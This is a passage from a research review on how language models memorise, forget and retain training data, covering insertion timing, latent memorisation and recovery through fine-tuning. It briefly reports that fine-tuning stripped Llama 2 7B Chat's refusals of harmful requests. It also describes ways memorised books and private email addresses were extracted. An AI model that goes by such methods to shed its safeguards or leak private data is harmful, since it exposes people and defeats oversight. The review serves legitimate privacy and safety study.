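Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, ran similar experiments on a more realistic scale. They trained pairs of language models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other material inserted. They decided at random whether each item would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed web documents that matched the insertions. Unlike in the OLMo study, differences between items with many and few copies therefore can't come from the items themselves, and the model could not have learned the text from a stray copy.

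To study timing, they trained additional 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, restricting the insertions to one quarter or one half of training. When all the insertions fell in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation of them on the tests used. The model that received them in the last quarter memorised more than one that received the same insertions spread over the whole run.

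Across intermediate checkpoints, the model's log-probability for passages with 256 copies rose while the insertions continued, peaked when they ended, and then declined. This was true whichever quarter the insertions were in. Even 256 copies do not make a passage permanent in a model of this size if none appear in the remaining three-quarters of training.

This result may not generalise, for two reasons. First, Wei and colleagues ran the timing experiments only on 1-billion-parameter models, and Lesci and colleagues found that larger models retain more. Second, Wei and colleagues describe their tests, which used losses, multiple-choice questions and prompted generation, as lower bounds on what a model has memorised. Content that these tests no longer detect may still be in the weights.

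Wei and colleagues also trained models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens with the same insertions. The models trained on more text memorised less on nearly every test, an effect the researchers call dilution. A passage with 256 copies appeared about once every 190 steps in the shorter run and once every 930 steps in the longer one. A plausible explanation is that the model forgot more between copies in the longer run, so each new copy had less remaining memory to reinforce.

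With the larger corpus, a loss-based membership test gave these results for passages from little-known books. Each figure is the probability that the test ranks a random inserted passage as more likely to have been in the training data than a random passage that was left out, so 0.5 is chance.

| Copies spread over training | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
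| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.0 |

The test did little better than guessing on passages that appeared once. On passages that appeared 64 times, it was almost always right for the larger model but often wrong for the smaller one.

### Why forgetting is possible but not guaranteed

Jagielski and colleagues also studied why forgetting happens, using problems simple enough to analyse exactly. They first showed that one early example can leave a permanent trace.

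Their example is k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of groups and places a centre at the average of each. They set it to find two groups in data that has three clumps, around −1, 0.03 and 1. The algorithm first receives ten points from each of the two outer clumps and, in some runs, one extra point at −0.01. It then receives 100 points from each of the three clumps.

- **Without the extra point,** the two centres start near −1 and 1. The middle clump at 0.03 is slightly closer to the right-hand centre (0.97 away) than to the left-hand one (1.03), so it joins the right-hand group.
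- **With the extra point,** the outcome flips. The extra point is slightly closer to the left-hand group, joins it, and pulls its centre from −1 to −0.91. The middle clump is now 0.94 from the left-hand centre and 0.97 from the right-hand one, so it joins the left-hand group.

Once 100 points have joined a group, its centre moves towards them, which makes the choice permanent. In 97% of 200 trials, an observer could tell from the final centres whether the extra point had been in the data. Adding more data from the same clumps does not undo the extra point's effect.

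An early training example can have a lasting effect on k-means because k-means has more than one stable solution, and the example can decide which one training reaches. Neural networks also have many possible solutions, so an early text could in principle have a lasting effect on a language model. But Jagielski and colleagues found no sign of this effect in the networks they trained, and suggest that current attacks may not be able to detect it.

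Their second problem is estimating the average of a stream of random numbers by gradient descent. Each step moves the current estimate towards the latest number x:

new estimate = old estimate − 2η × (old estimate − x)

With a learning rate η of 0.1, the new estimate is 80% of the old one plus 20% of x. Suppose two runs start from the same estimate. The first number is 1 in one run and −1 in the other, and after that both receive random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The first step leaves the estimates 0.4 apart. Each later step multiplies the expected gap by 0.8, so after 20 of them it is 0.4 × 0.8²⁰, or about 0.005. By then the random numbers have given each estimate a standard deviation of about 0.33, roughly 70 times the gap, so someone who sees only the final estimate can hardly tell which number came first.

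Jagielski and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let v be the planted number, measured from zero, σ the standard deviation of the ordinary data, and k the number of later steps. For any learning rate between 0 and 0.5, the Rényi divergence between the two sets of possible outcomes is at most

2α/k × v²/σ²

Rényi divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, with α setting how much weight it gives to large differences. A small divergence limits how well any membership test can do. The bound halves when k doubles. It is 25 times as high for a planted number of 5 as for one of 1, so reaching the same guarantee for the more extreme number takes 25 times as many steps. This agrees with the finding that image classifiers forget unusual examples more slowly.

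In this problem, forgetting depends on the observer not knowing the later data. The expected gap of 0.005 is tiny but not zero. If both runs receive the same later numbers, an attacker who knows those numbers and their order can repeat the calculation for each possible first number and see which result matches. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on a small image classifier and could still identify planted examples with 97% accuracy after 95 further passes over the data.

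For a large language model, such an attack would mean repeating the entire training run, and it would only confirm a text that the attacker already had. The result matters more for understanding forgetting. A model can count as having forgotten a text even if later training hasn't removed every trace of it. The effects of other data may just hide the trace, and a tester who knows more about that data may still find it.

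### What happens to released models

Developers usually train a released model for much less time than it took to pretrain it. Two comparisons suggest that most memorised text survives this later training.

Meditron-7B is a version of Meta's open model Llama 2 with further pretraining on medical text, including clinical guidelines. Li and colleagues tested whether it could reproduce those guidelines before and after fine-tuning on medical exam questions. The share of test passages for which it copied at least 50 consecutive tokens fell only from 8.85% to 7.90%.

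They also checked whether both versions reproduced the same passages, and report an overlap of about 70%. This is the number of passages that both versions reproduced divided by the number that either reproduced, so it understates retention. With 50-token prompts, 71.8% of the combined set came from both versions, 19.0% only from the earlier version and 9.2% only from the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model therefore kept 79% of the passages the earlier version had reproduced (71.8 ÷ (71.8 + 19.0)). With 500-token prompts it kept 93%. For abstracts of medical papers the share ranged from 59% to 78%, though the model had memorised very few of those to begin with.

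The 9.2% is interesting because the fine-tuning data consisted of exam questions, not guidelines. Small changes in the weights can apparently make a model start copying a passage exactly, as well as stop. Some of the cycles in the OLMo study may have the same cause. Many of the retained passages were probably copies of the website disclaimer that accounted for nearly half of the guideline passages Li and colleagues read, so the result is weaker evidence about rare text.

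Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed English text, with DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens. Two-thirds of those tokens were Danish, and the rest came from Comma's original dataset, the Common Pile. They gave both models the first 50 tokens of 1,000 Common Pile documents, sampled ten continuations for each, and searched the whole dataset for matches.

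The share of continuations containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from the Common Pile fell from 13.6% in Comma to 11.4% in DFM Decoder. The share reproducing the document's own next 50 tokens fell from 2.15% to 1.93%. These declines were small, but the new training was also small, at 1.5% of the 2 trillion tokens already used to train Comma. It also included about 10 billion tokens from the old dataset, a form of replay. Much of the copied text was duplicated licences, code and templates, which replay would be especially likely to refresh.

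The result also depended on the prompt. With no prompt, DFM Decoder mostly wrote Danish, and only 1.9% of its outputs contained a long passage from the Common Pile. With a single common English word as the prompt, the share rose to 6.5%, compared with 10.9% for Comma. A tester who only sampled without a prompt would have concluded that the Danish training had removed nearly all the English text.

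### Why the studies disagree

The main studies differ in whether the model kept seeing the text, how much training followed, and how they measured memorisation.

| Study | Text tested | Further exposure? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leybzon and Kervadec | Openings of web documents | Probably, through copies | Exact 32-token continuation | Early text mostly stays |
| *Pythia* | Openings of training sequences | Probably, for much of it | Exact copying | Order makes little difference |
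| Lesci and colleagues | Random training text | Rarely | Average log-probability | Recent text is strongest |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Planted examples | None | Membership and exposure | Fades, more slowly if repeated |
| Wei and colleagues, timing runs | Planted text | None after a set point | Loss, multiple choice and generation | Fades |
| Li and colleagues | Clinical guidelines | Probably little | Exact 50-token copying | Mostly stays through fine-tuning |
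| Barmina and colleagues | Common Pile text | Yes, a third of new data | Copied spans of 50 tokens or more | Mostly stays |

Continued exposure to the text explains most of the disagreement between studies. Memorisation faded in the experiments that reliably withdrew the text and then trained for a long time. The studies that found persistence either could not rule out further copies or followed the text through a relatively short period of training. Copies that come close together strengthen the initial memory, so it takes longer to fade, but copies spread throughout training keep renewing it, so it may never fade.

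Whether a model appears to have forgotten something can also depend on the measure. In the image experiments, the classifier's accuracy on the planted images settled within 20,000 steps, as if it had forgotten them completely, but when the membership test identified an image as training data, it was still right 70% of the time. In their 8-billion-parameter model, Wei and colleagues could use the loss to detect passages that had been repeated four times, but extraction only began to show a difference at 16 copies.

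Testing with short continuations can cause the opposite error, making a model seem to have memorised text it was never trained on. Barmina and colleagues cite a test in which a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model reproduced 10-token continuations of unseen passages about 24% as often as those of training passages. It reproduced 50-token continuations only 0.02% of the time for unseen passages, compared with 0.74% for training passages. The OLMo-7B study used an intermediate length of 32 tokens and had no comparison with unseen text.

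An average can hide rare cases that matter. Lesci and colleagues sampled 100 texts from each group of about 1 million. If one text in every 1,000 remained extractable, a sample of that size would have only about a 10% chance of including any. Hundreds of texts in each group could therefore survive word for word even if, as they found, a typical text leaves no significant trace. Someone whose medical record is in the data needs to know about these exceptions, and planted examples that are unusual or heavily repeated are a better way to test for them.

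### Where to put sensitive data

These disagreements have led to conflicting advice for developers who must train on some sensitive text. Leybzon and Kervadec tentatively recommend placing it in the middle of training, while Lesci et al. and Wei et al. recommend placing it early.

The argument for the middle of training is that memorisation in OLMo grew fastest near the start and jumped at the very end. The early growth probably reflects common wording, for the reasons given above. The jump at the end appears because the researchers counted only sequences that the final checkpoint reproduced. When they selected sequences by the checkpoint at 75% of training instead, the jump moved to that checkpoint. They say that only a controlled experiment could confirm their advice, and the timing runs by Wei and colleagues come close to one.

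Those runs strongly support keeping sensitive text away from the end of training. The evidence for putting it at the beginning rather than the middle is weaker. Jagielski and colleagues found little difference between canaries inserted 10% and 50% of the way through training their language model, although the model had barely learned either set. The amount of training that follows the text probably matters more than its exact position. By the same reasoning, developers who want the model to retain a text should place it late in training or repeat it throughout.

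Placing text early in training helps protect it only if it doesn't reappear later. A phone number in the first 10% of the data gains little protection if the web page containing it appears again in the last 10%, so developers need to find and remove both exact copies and near-copies.

Placing sensitive examples early also helps much less in fine-tuning. A developer who makes three passes over a small dataset shows the model every example again in the final pass, whatever the order. Putting sensitive examples in an early round and continuing from those weights leaves only a little training afterwards. In the timing runs, 75 billion tokens followed the first-quarter insertions. A later fine-tuning round with three passes over 1 million tokens provides 3 million, 25,000 times fewer. Developers therefore shouldn't count on a few later rounds to make a model forget what it memorised in the first.

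## When a model stops producing something, is it gone?

Content that a model has stopped producing is often still there. Researchers have recovered lost answers, private details and long passages of books from models that had stopped producing them, in several cases without showing the model the missing content again. Some of these recoveries are weaker evidence than they look, because a model can also produce a text by predicting it well or piecing it together from the prompt. According to *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a failed attempt to draw content directly out of a model shows neither that training deleted it nor that it is still intact.

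### Lost answers that came back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on details about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

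To find out whether the facts were gone, they took checkpoints from this last stage, retrained each for a single pass on half of the original questions and answers, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the held-out half was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and 96% for the final one. The retraining data contained none of the tested answers, so they must have been in the model's weights all along. The true gap may be larger, because the 10% counts answers with a correct first token, while the 96% counts only answers that were correct throughout.

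Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They think the model kept the facts but lost "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to that kind of question. They saw similar swings when they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded while it trained on a later one.

They also restored lost safety behaviour. A small fine-tuning run had cut the rate at which Llama 2 7B Chat refused harmful requests from 100% to zero, and training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people that the model still stored what it had stopped producing, because the ten examples demonstrated the same behaviour that the test measured. Refusing is simple enough that a model might learn it afresh from ten examples, but a model couldn't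 learn thousands of unrelated birthdays that way.

Changing the prompt is a cleaner test than retraining because it doesn't change the weights. Palit and colleagues cite work by Kotha and colleagues (2024) in which a different prompt restored capabilities that a model had lost. If the new prompt doesn't contain the answer or teach the skill, and the model succeeds, then the weights still held that answer or skill.

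Palit and colleagues partly restored a model's recall of old facts by continuing to train it on new ones. They pretrained the model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new biographies whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed early, before the model had learned the new facts. It partly returned as the model learned them, although the old biographies never reappeared in training, then declined slowly and did not recover. When the new answers overlapped with both old sets, recall of both declined steadily from the start. A single test could therefore have missed either the recovery or the slow loss that followed it.

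A model that has lost access to a fact may still give an answer when asked about it. In experiments for *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on invented facts one after another, using repeated statements of each. The model later failed every test question about some of these facts, usually answering with the newest fact it had learned. Statements of the lost facts still kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when the model learned them, although later training on similarly worded sentences may account for some of that. When the researchers trained on varied examples of each fact instead, the model lost only three facts in this way.

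### Text that a model saw only once

Each fact in these experiments appeared many times in training, or the researchers trained on it until the model knew it. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, make the bolder claim that a model can keep a text it saw only once, even while it fails to reproduce it. They studied Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, another open model with published training data. They chose passages from early in training that appeared only once and that a standard compression program shrank by less than a fifth. The compression test excluded repetitive text such as lists of numbers.

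They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each passage and compared its greedy continuation with the true next 64 tokens. They scored each continuation by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. A distance of 0 means an exact copy, and a distance near 64 means the model wrote something unrelated.

The researchers repeated the test on Pythia every 3,000 steps between steps 10,000 and 43,000. The distance for each passage rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next, but the average showed no trend. The spread of the distances did not grow either, though it would have if each passage had drifted at random. The model could not reproduce some passages at step 10,000 but produced them almost word for word by step 19,000, although the researchers' search found no repeats in the data.

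The average would stay flat even if the few memorised passages were fading, because the vast majority of passages were not memorised at either of the first two checkpoints. The direction of individual changes is more informative: passages moved towards an exact copy about as often as away from one. But the model was also still getting better at predicting text in general, which would bring some continuations closer to the original even if the model had no memory of it.

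Duan and colleagues then tested whether the missing passages were already in the weights at step 10,000. They selected passages with a distance above 50 at that step and below 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They went back to the step-10,000 weights, added a small random number to each, and asked for the continuation again. They did this 200 times and kept the closest result for each passage. These results were about as close to the passages as the step-19,000 model's output. Random noise carries no information about any text, so they concluded that the passages had been in the weights all along. They call this latent memorisation, and suggest that further training affects such passages much as random noise does, sometimes exposing them and sometimes hiding them.

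Keeping the best of 200 attempts flatters the result. If each noisy copy of the model had only a 1% chance of reproducing a passage, at least one of the 200 would succeed 87% of the time. Duan and colleagues made three comparisons that bear on this:

- They gave the same 200 attempts to passages that the model had trained on but never reproduced during the period studied. The noise did not recover them.
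- They did the same with passages that the model had not yet seen, with the same result.
- They left the weights alone and sampled 200 continuations at each of four temperatures, which set how random the sampling is. None of the four reliably recovered the latent passages.

These comparisons rule out luck as the explanation, and a rough calculation supports this conclusion. Choosing the best of 200 attempts can supply at most log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits of information about a passage. At the 3 bits per token assumed earlier, 64 tokens contain 192 bits, so almost all the information in a close match must have come from the weights.

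But a model's weights may store a passage or just be good at predicting text like it, and the comparisons don't distinguish the two. The researchers selected the latent passages because a later checkpoint produced them, which favours predictable text, and the first comparison group because the model never produced it, which favours unpredictable text. They did not choose the unseen passages for being easy to produce. Latent passages also had a lower loss than the others, and Duan and colleagues propose using loss to detect them, but predictable text has a low loss too. The sampling comparison doesn't distinguish storage from prediction either. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces all 64 tokens, but a random sample at ordinary temperature gets them all right only about once in 850 attempts.

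The published examples add to this doubt. One is an automated message from a chat channel for the Ubuntu operating system, telling a visitor where to find help in Spanish. Another is a blog's disclaimer about product claims. Text like this exists in many slightly different versions. The researchers looked for repeats by searching for matching runs of 30 tokens or more, which can miss reworded versions. Most of the rare passages that Huang and colleagues examined were templates or variants like these, and in some cases a checkpoint saved before the model saw the passage could already produce it.

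Models can also complete passages whose exact wording they have never seen. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised sequences from the training data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model trained without them still completed a significant fraction word for word when tested on 25-token continuations. A stricter version of the noise experiment would therefore add the same noise to an otherwise identical model that had never trained on the latent passages. If that model produced them too, good prediction rather than memory would explain the result.

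*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a similar twin comparison, but without the noise. Researchers inserted documents once each at different points in the training of OLMo 2 and measured the effect of each copy against a control model. The effects shrank as training continued, even though the model and its control saw identical data after the copy. The earliest documents kept only 21% of their peak effect, while late ones kept up to 82%. The early documents had started with a stronger effect, probably because the learning rate was higher when the model saw them, so by the end of training they were about as detectable as later ones. Measuring only at that point would have made the memory look permanent.

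One exposure can leave a measurable trace for a long time, but later training overwrites most of it. The noise experiment shows that one failed extraction test is little proof that a text is gone, since a tiny change to the weights can make the model produce it. The experiment is much weaker evidence that models commonly keep rare passages intact after seeing them once.

### Private details that surface after later training

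Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect to the noise. For *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, into Wikipedia text, with each address appearing exactly once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on this text and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of training. They then gave each checkpoint 25,000 short prompts from web pages and searched its output for the addresses.

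The model did not produce some addresses at the first checkpoint after it trained on them, but did produce them at a later one. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and in their experiments it made up to a third of all memorisation. They also found it in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, but it was less prominent in smaller versions of GPT-2.

They first checked whether these addresses would have surfaced eventually, regardless of the later data. For each of four addresses, they went back to the point where the model had seen it and continued training on different data, repeating this seven times. The address became extractable in only 36% of these runs on average, so the content of the later data made a difference. They then took 177 assisted addresses and repeated the relevant stretch of training without any text containing the names in those addresses. Only 10 of the addresses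 still appeared. The best predictor of which addresses would surface was the number of two-token sequences they shared with the new data.

In assisted memorisation, the later text often showed the model part of the email address again, such as a surname, so the model was not always recovering the address without re-exposure. An address made of a first name, a surname and a company's domain is also easy to construct from its parts, and the model did produce some addresses that were not in its training data. It may therefore have constructed some of the matching addresses by luck. One could estimate how many by counting how often the model produced real addresses of the same kind that the researchers had left out of training.

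The owner of the address is exposed in either case. For a developer who fine-tunes in rounds, a privacy test is therefore valid only for the checkpoint it was run on. A model that outputs no customer addresses after round two may output some after round three, particularly if the new data contains similar names. Borkar and colleagues recommend that privacy audits cover all the data a model has been trained on, not just the data from the latest stage. Developers who restart from the base model need such audits too.

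### Books that a model had stopped reciting

Companies usually turn a base model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good replies. They often add training or filters that stop it from reciting copyrighted text. To test what happens to the stored text, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, gave passages from nine books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, to versions of Llama 3.1 70B. They scored how closely the next 30 tokens each version produced matched the original, from 0 to 1.

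For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the base model's median score was a perfect 1. The instruction-tuned model scored close to zero, but brief fine-tuning on other books brought its score back to about 0.9. Scores rose noticeably for five of the nine books. The four that stayed low were two little-known books and two that Project Gutenberg had released after the model's training data ended. If the fine-tuning had only taught the model to write convincing continuations, scores for the two later releases should have risen too. The same fine-tuning did not improve the base model's scores, which suggests that it removed a restriction rather than adding knowledge of the books.

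Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported much larger recoveries from commercial models. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The longest unbroken copy was more than 460 words long. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7% of a book on average and never copied more than 26 words in a row. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose base model is public, the share reproduced reached 92% in the base model, fell to 10–25% after instruction tuning, and rose again to 50–80% after further fine-tuning.

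Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the general finding but calls the measurement behind the 85–90% figure invalid. Cooper points out that researchers already knew fine-tuning can bring out text memorised earlier. Nasr and colleagues, Cooper among them, had used fine-tuning to recover training data from ChatGPT, including parts of news articles. In earlier work, researchers had also extracted an entire Harry Potter book from an open model.

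Cooper objects mainly to how Liu and colleagues count reproduced words. They count a word if it falls within any run of at least five words that matches the book, and they pool the matches from a very large number of outputs. Five words is far short of the usual minimum of 50 tokens, which Cooper puts at about 37 words, and runs that short, such as "two cups on the table", can easily match by coincidence. The prompts also contained information from the tested passages, so a capable model could have assembled some short matches from the prompt. Of the 243 combinations of book and model, 24 scored between 20% and 51% even though no single output copied more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to match.

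Cooper adds that the study lacks the most useful control, running the whole test on books published after the models' training data ended. Without it, nobody can say how a model would score on a book it had never seen. In one of the study's own controls, which Liu and colleagues described as near-zero extraction, GPT-4o still scored 19% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, and its longest copied run was only 18 words.

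A revised version of the study breaks the scores down by the length of each matching run of words. When the researchers tested books by authors other than the one they had fine-tuned on, 77% of the counted words came from runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% from runs of more than 50. But in GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games*. Neither coincidence nor the prompt could plausibly account for that much exact text. The revision also compares the test books with unrelated books and finds far fewer matches, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the scores but doesn't rule out matches assembled from the prompt. So there is strong evidence that these models stored large parts of a few very popular books, but a score of 85–90% doesn't mean that a model can recite nearly all of a book.

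These results don't show what an ordinary user can get from the deployed model. Cooper notes that fine-tuning in the earlier ChatGPT work changed the model, so the researchers were no longer testing the one most people use. Most of the recovered fragments were also short, mixed with other text and possibly out of order, and someone would need a copy of the book to pick them out. Cooper therefore rejects Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the output could replace buying the book.

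The fine-tuning data did not contain the tested books, so the long passages the fine-tuned model produced must already have been stored in the deployed model's weights. Ordinary users of the deployed model don't normally see that text. A developer who builds on such a model inherits whatever it has stored, and may bring some of it out by accident.

### Why fast relearning is weaker evidence

A tester can also retrain a model on the missing content itself and measure how quickly the model relearns it. If the model relearns it faster than it learns new content of the same kind, it may have kept something from the original training. Researchers call this advantage "savings".

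Savings, or faster relearning, are weaker evidence of storage than recovery without re-exposure, because the retraining supplies the answer. The model trained by Zheng and colleagues answered the held-out questions even though its retraining had not included those answers. But if a model names Pellam Shipping just after training on "Tomas Reuter works for Pellam Shipping", it may have learned the fact from scratch. Only the speed of learning is evidence that the fact was stored earlier, and there are other possible reasons for that speed. The model may have become better at answering questions about employers, or it may find the name easy to predict.

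Suppose the model relearns that Reuter works for Pellam in 4 steps but needs 10 to learn the employer of someone it has never seen. It could be faster because it still remembers the link to Pellam or because it is familiar with Reuter. If it also needs only 4 steps to learn that Reuter works for a firm he never had any connection with, the advantage comes from familiarity with Reuter.

Relearning speed is harder to interpret for broad skills. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another. When retrained on the first language, the models showed a speed advantage, measured by the number of steps needed to reach a set accuracy. The researchers then swapped groups of layers between models to locate the source of this advantage. A model could relearn a language faster because it had kept some general knowledge of its sounds, so the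 result is weak evidence about whether models keep individual facts.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) tested single facts more carefully, comparing facts that a model had learned and then mostly lost with facts it had never learned, with exposure matched between the two groups. The model relearned the lost facts faster in all three runs, with an average advantage of 0.177 in natural-log units. A third group, in which the model had practised the same kind of question with a wrong answer, showed no advantage over the never-learned facts (−0.002), so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the faster relearning.

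Even this result shows only that some trace of the facts remained. If the weights still make Pellam very slightly more likely than other firms, the model may relearn the name faster even though no prompt could produce it. The tester must also know the right answer in advance to retrain on it. Savings show a developer who wants to restore an old skill how much training it will take. A developer who needs to know whether a model can leak a customer's data should use tests that withhold the answer, such as a changed prompt or retraining on other people's facts.

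## Why do later updates leave stored content in place?

Training on new text changes a stored fact only to the extent that the model uses the same internal features for both. Most pairs of texts share few features, and once the model predicts the new text well, there is little error left to correct. Old content can therefore last through a lot of unrelated training. But if many new facts resemble the old ones and all change the weights in the same direction, a model can stop producing the old facts within a few dozen steps, even though its weights still hold them.

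### What one gradient step does to an old fact

Researchers often model factual recall as a lookup. The model turns a question such as "Tomas Reuter works for" into a key, a list of numbers that represents the question internally. The weights turn this key into a score for every possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the most probable. In the simplest version, the weights form a single grid of numbers, W:

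score of answer y = u(y) · (W × key)

Here u(y) is a list of numbers that stands for answer y, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use this model to derive how training on one fact affects another. Suppose a developer trains on the sentence "Ana Brandt works for Orsett Bank". One gradient step changes the weights by

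change in W = η × error × new key

The error is the list for Orsett Bank minus the average list for all possible answers, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. Putting the changed weights back into the score for Reuter's employer gives

change in old score of y = η × (u(y) · error) × (new key · old key)

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. For keys of length 1, it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. If the overlap is 0, the step does not change Reuter's scores, however wrong the model was about Brandt.

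The error also shrinks as the model learns. If the probability the model assigns to Orsett Bank as Brandt's employer rises from 0.01 to 0.99, the error falls about a hundredfold, so further passes over the same sentence have almost no effect on Reuter.

### How many updates it takes to hide a fact

Suppose a model scores Pellam Shipping 4 higher than Orsett Bank as Reuter's employer, which makes Pellam about 55 times as probable. The developer then trains the model on other people who work for Orsett. Learning each new fact raises Orsett's score relative to Pellam's by 5 for the person it describes. For Reuter, the relative score changes by 5 times the overlap between that person's key and his.

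**With unrelated keys,** the overlap is small and random. Palit and colleagues note that the overlap between two random keys of length 1 in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d. In 1,024 dimensions, the typical overlap is 1/√1,024, or about 0.03, so each new fact moves Reuter's scores by about 0.16. Some of these changes favour Orsett and others favour Pellam, so they mostly cancel, and the typical total after n facts is 0.16 × √n. That total reaches 4 after about 650 new facts. Even then, only about one in six old facts with the same lead would have lost it, because the total has to be both large enough and in the wrong direction.

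If the keys are all related through a shared component that gives them an overlap of 0.3, each new fact moves Reuter's scores by 1.5 towards Orsett. Three facts move them by 4.5, and the model now answers "Orsett Bank".

This example simplifies a real model in several ways. It has one layer, its keys never change, and every new fact favours the same rival answer at full strength. If the new facts named many different employers, most of them would have little effect on the comparison between Pellam and Orsett. Kaplan and colleagues allow for varied answers and estimate that an old fact's chance of being forgotten depends on

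lead ÷ (η × √(S/d))

where S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. The smaller this ratio, the more likely the model is to forget the fact. They use the formula only to predict which facts are at greater risk, not how many the model will forget.

That caution is justified. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested a similar approximation on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For small weight changes during fine-tuning, the predicted and actual changes in each old answer's lead had correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked, and five predictions of actual forgetting failed. The overlap formula explains what puts an old fact at risk, but we can't use it to calculate how many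 steps of fine-tuning the fact will survive.

### Testing whether overlap matters

Kaplan and colleagues tested the role of overlap by teaching Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an open language model, the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million places with assembled names lowered its accuracy on facts it already knew by 39 percentage points, while learning places with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale from a thousand to a million places.

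They also made two intermediate versions by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
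| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Another of their experiments supports the claim that only data the model has not yet learned disturbs old facts. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of questions it could already answer and questions it could not. Its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points while it learned the new answers, then levelled off once it had learned them. When they left out the unfamiliar questions, accuracy on the other facts stayed stable.

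*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct intervention. The researchers froze the parts of a model that two tasks both relied on, then trained the remaining weights on one task. For every model and pair of tasks, performance on the other task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing any part of a model limits how much it can change, so some of the gain may not depend on the frozen parts being shared.

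The table's result for random identifiers does not seem to fit the simple account. They caused very little forgetting, although their similarity to real cities was 0.45, higher than the 0.3 that hid Reuter's employer after three updates. This is probably because the new places belonged to many different countries. Their keys had a lot in common, but the updates pushed old facts towards different answers, so their effects mostly cancelled out.

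### How new facts can hide old ones all at once

The pushes did not cancel in the experiment by Palit and colleagues in which recall of old biographies collapsed and then partly returned. The old biographies covered two groups, A and B, of 2,000 people each, and gave six details per person, such as birthplace and employer. The researchers randomly split the possible answers for each detail in half, one half for group A and the other for group B. They pretrained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, until it knew every fact about both groups, then fine-tuned it on 500 new people. The new people's details came from both halves in one version, C, and only from group B's half in the other, B′.

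C caused only a slow decline. With B′, recall of group B stayed almost intact through the early steps, but recall of group A fell to 12% after about 50 steps, then partly recovered and later declined again. In a second transformer, which included the feed-forward layers of an ordinary language model, recall of A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%.

Even at the lowest point of the first collapse, the model retained most of the facts about group A. For 86% of them, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half. The model had shifted towards the answers in the other half as a whole.

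**Why recall collapses.** All the questions about one detail have similar wording, so their keys share a component. Palit and colleagues built a simplified model in which this component gives any two keys an overlap of about α. When the new answers all come from one half, the errors on the new facts also have something in common, because each of them pushes the model towards that half. The resulting movement of every old fact's internal state is approximately

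speed of movement = −α × average error on the new facts

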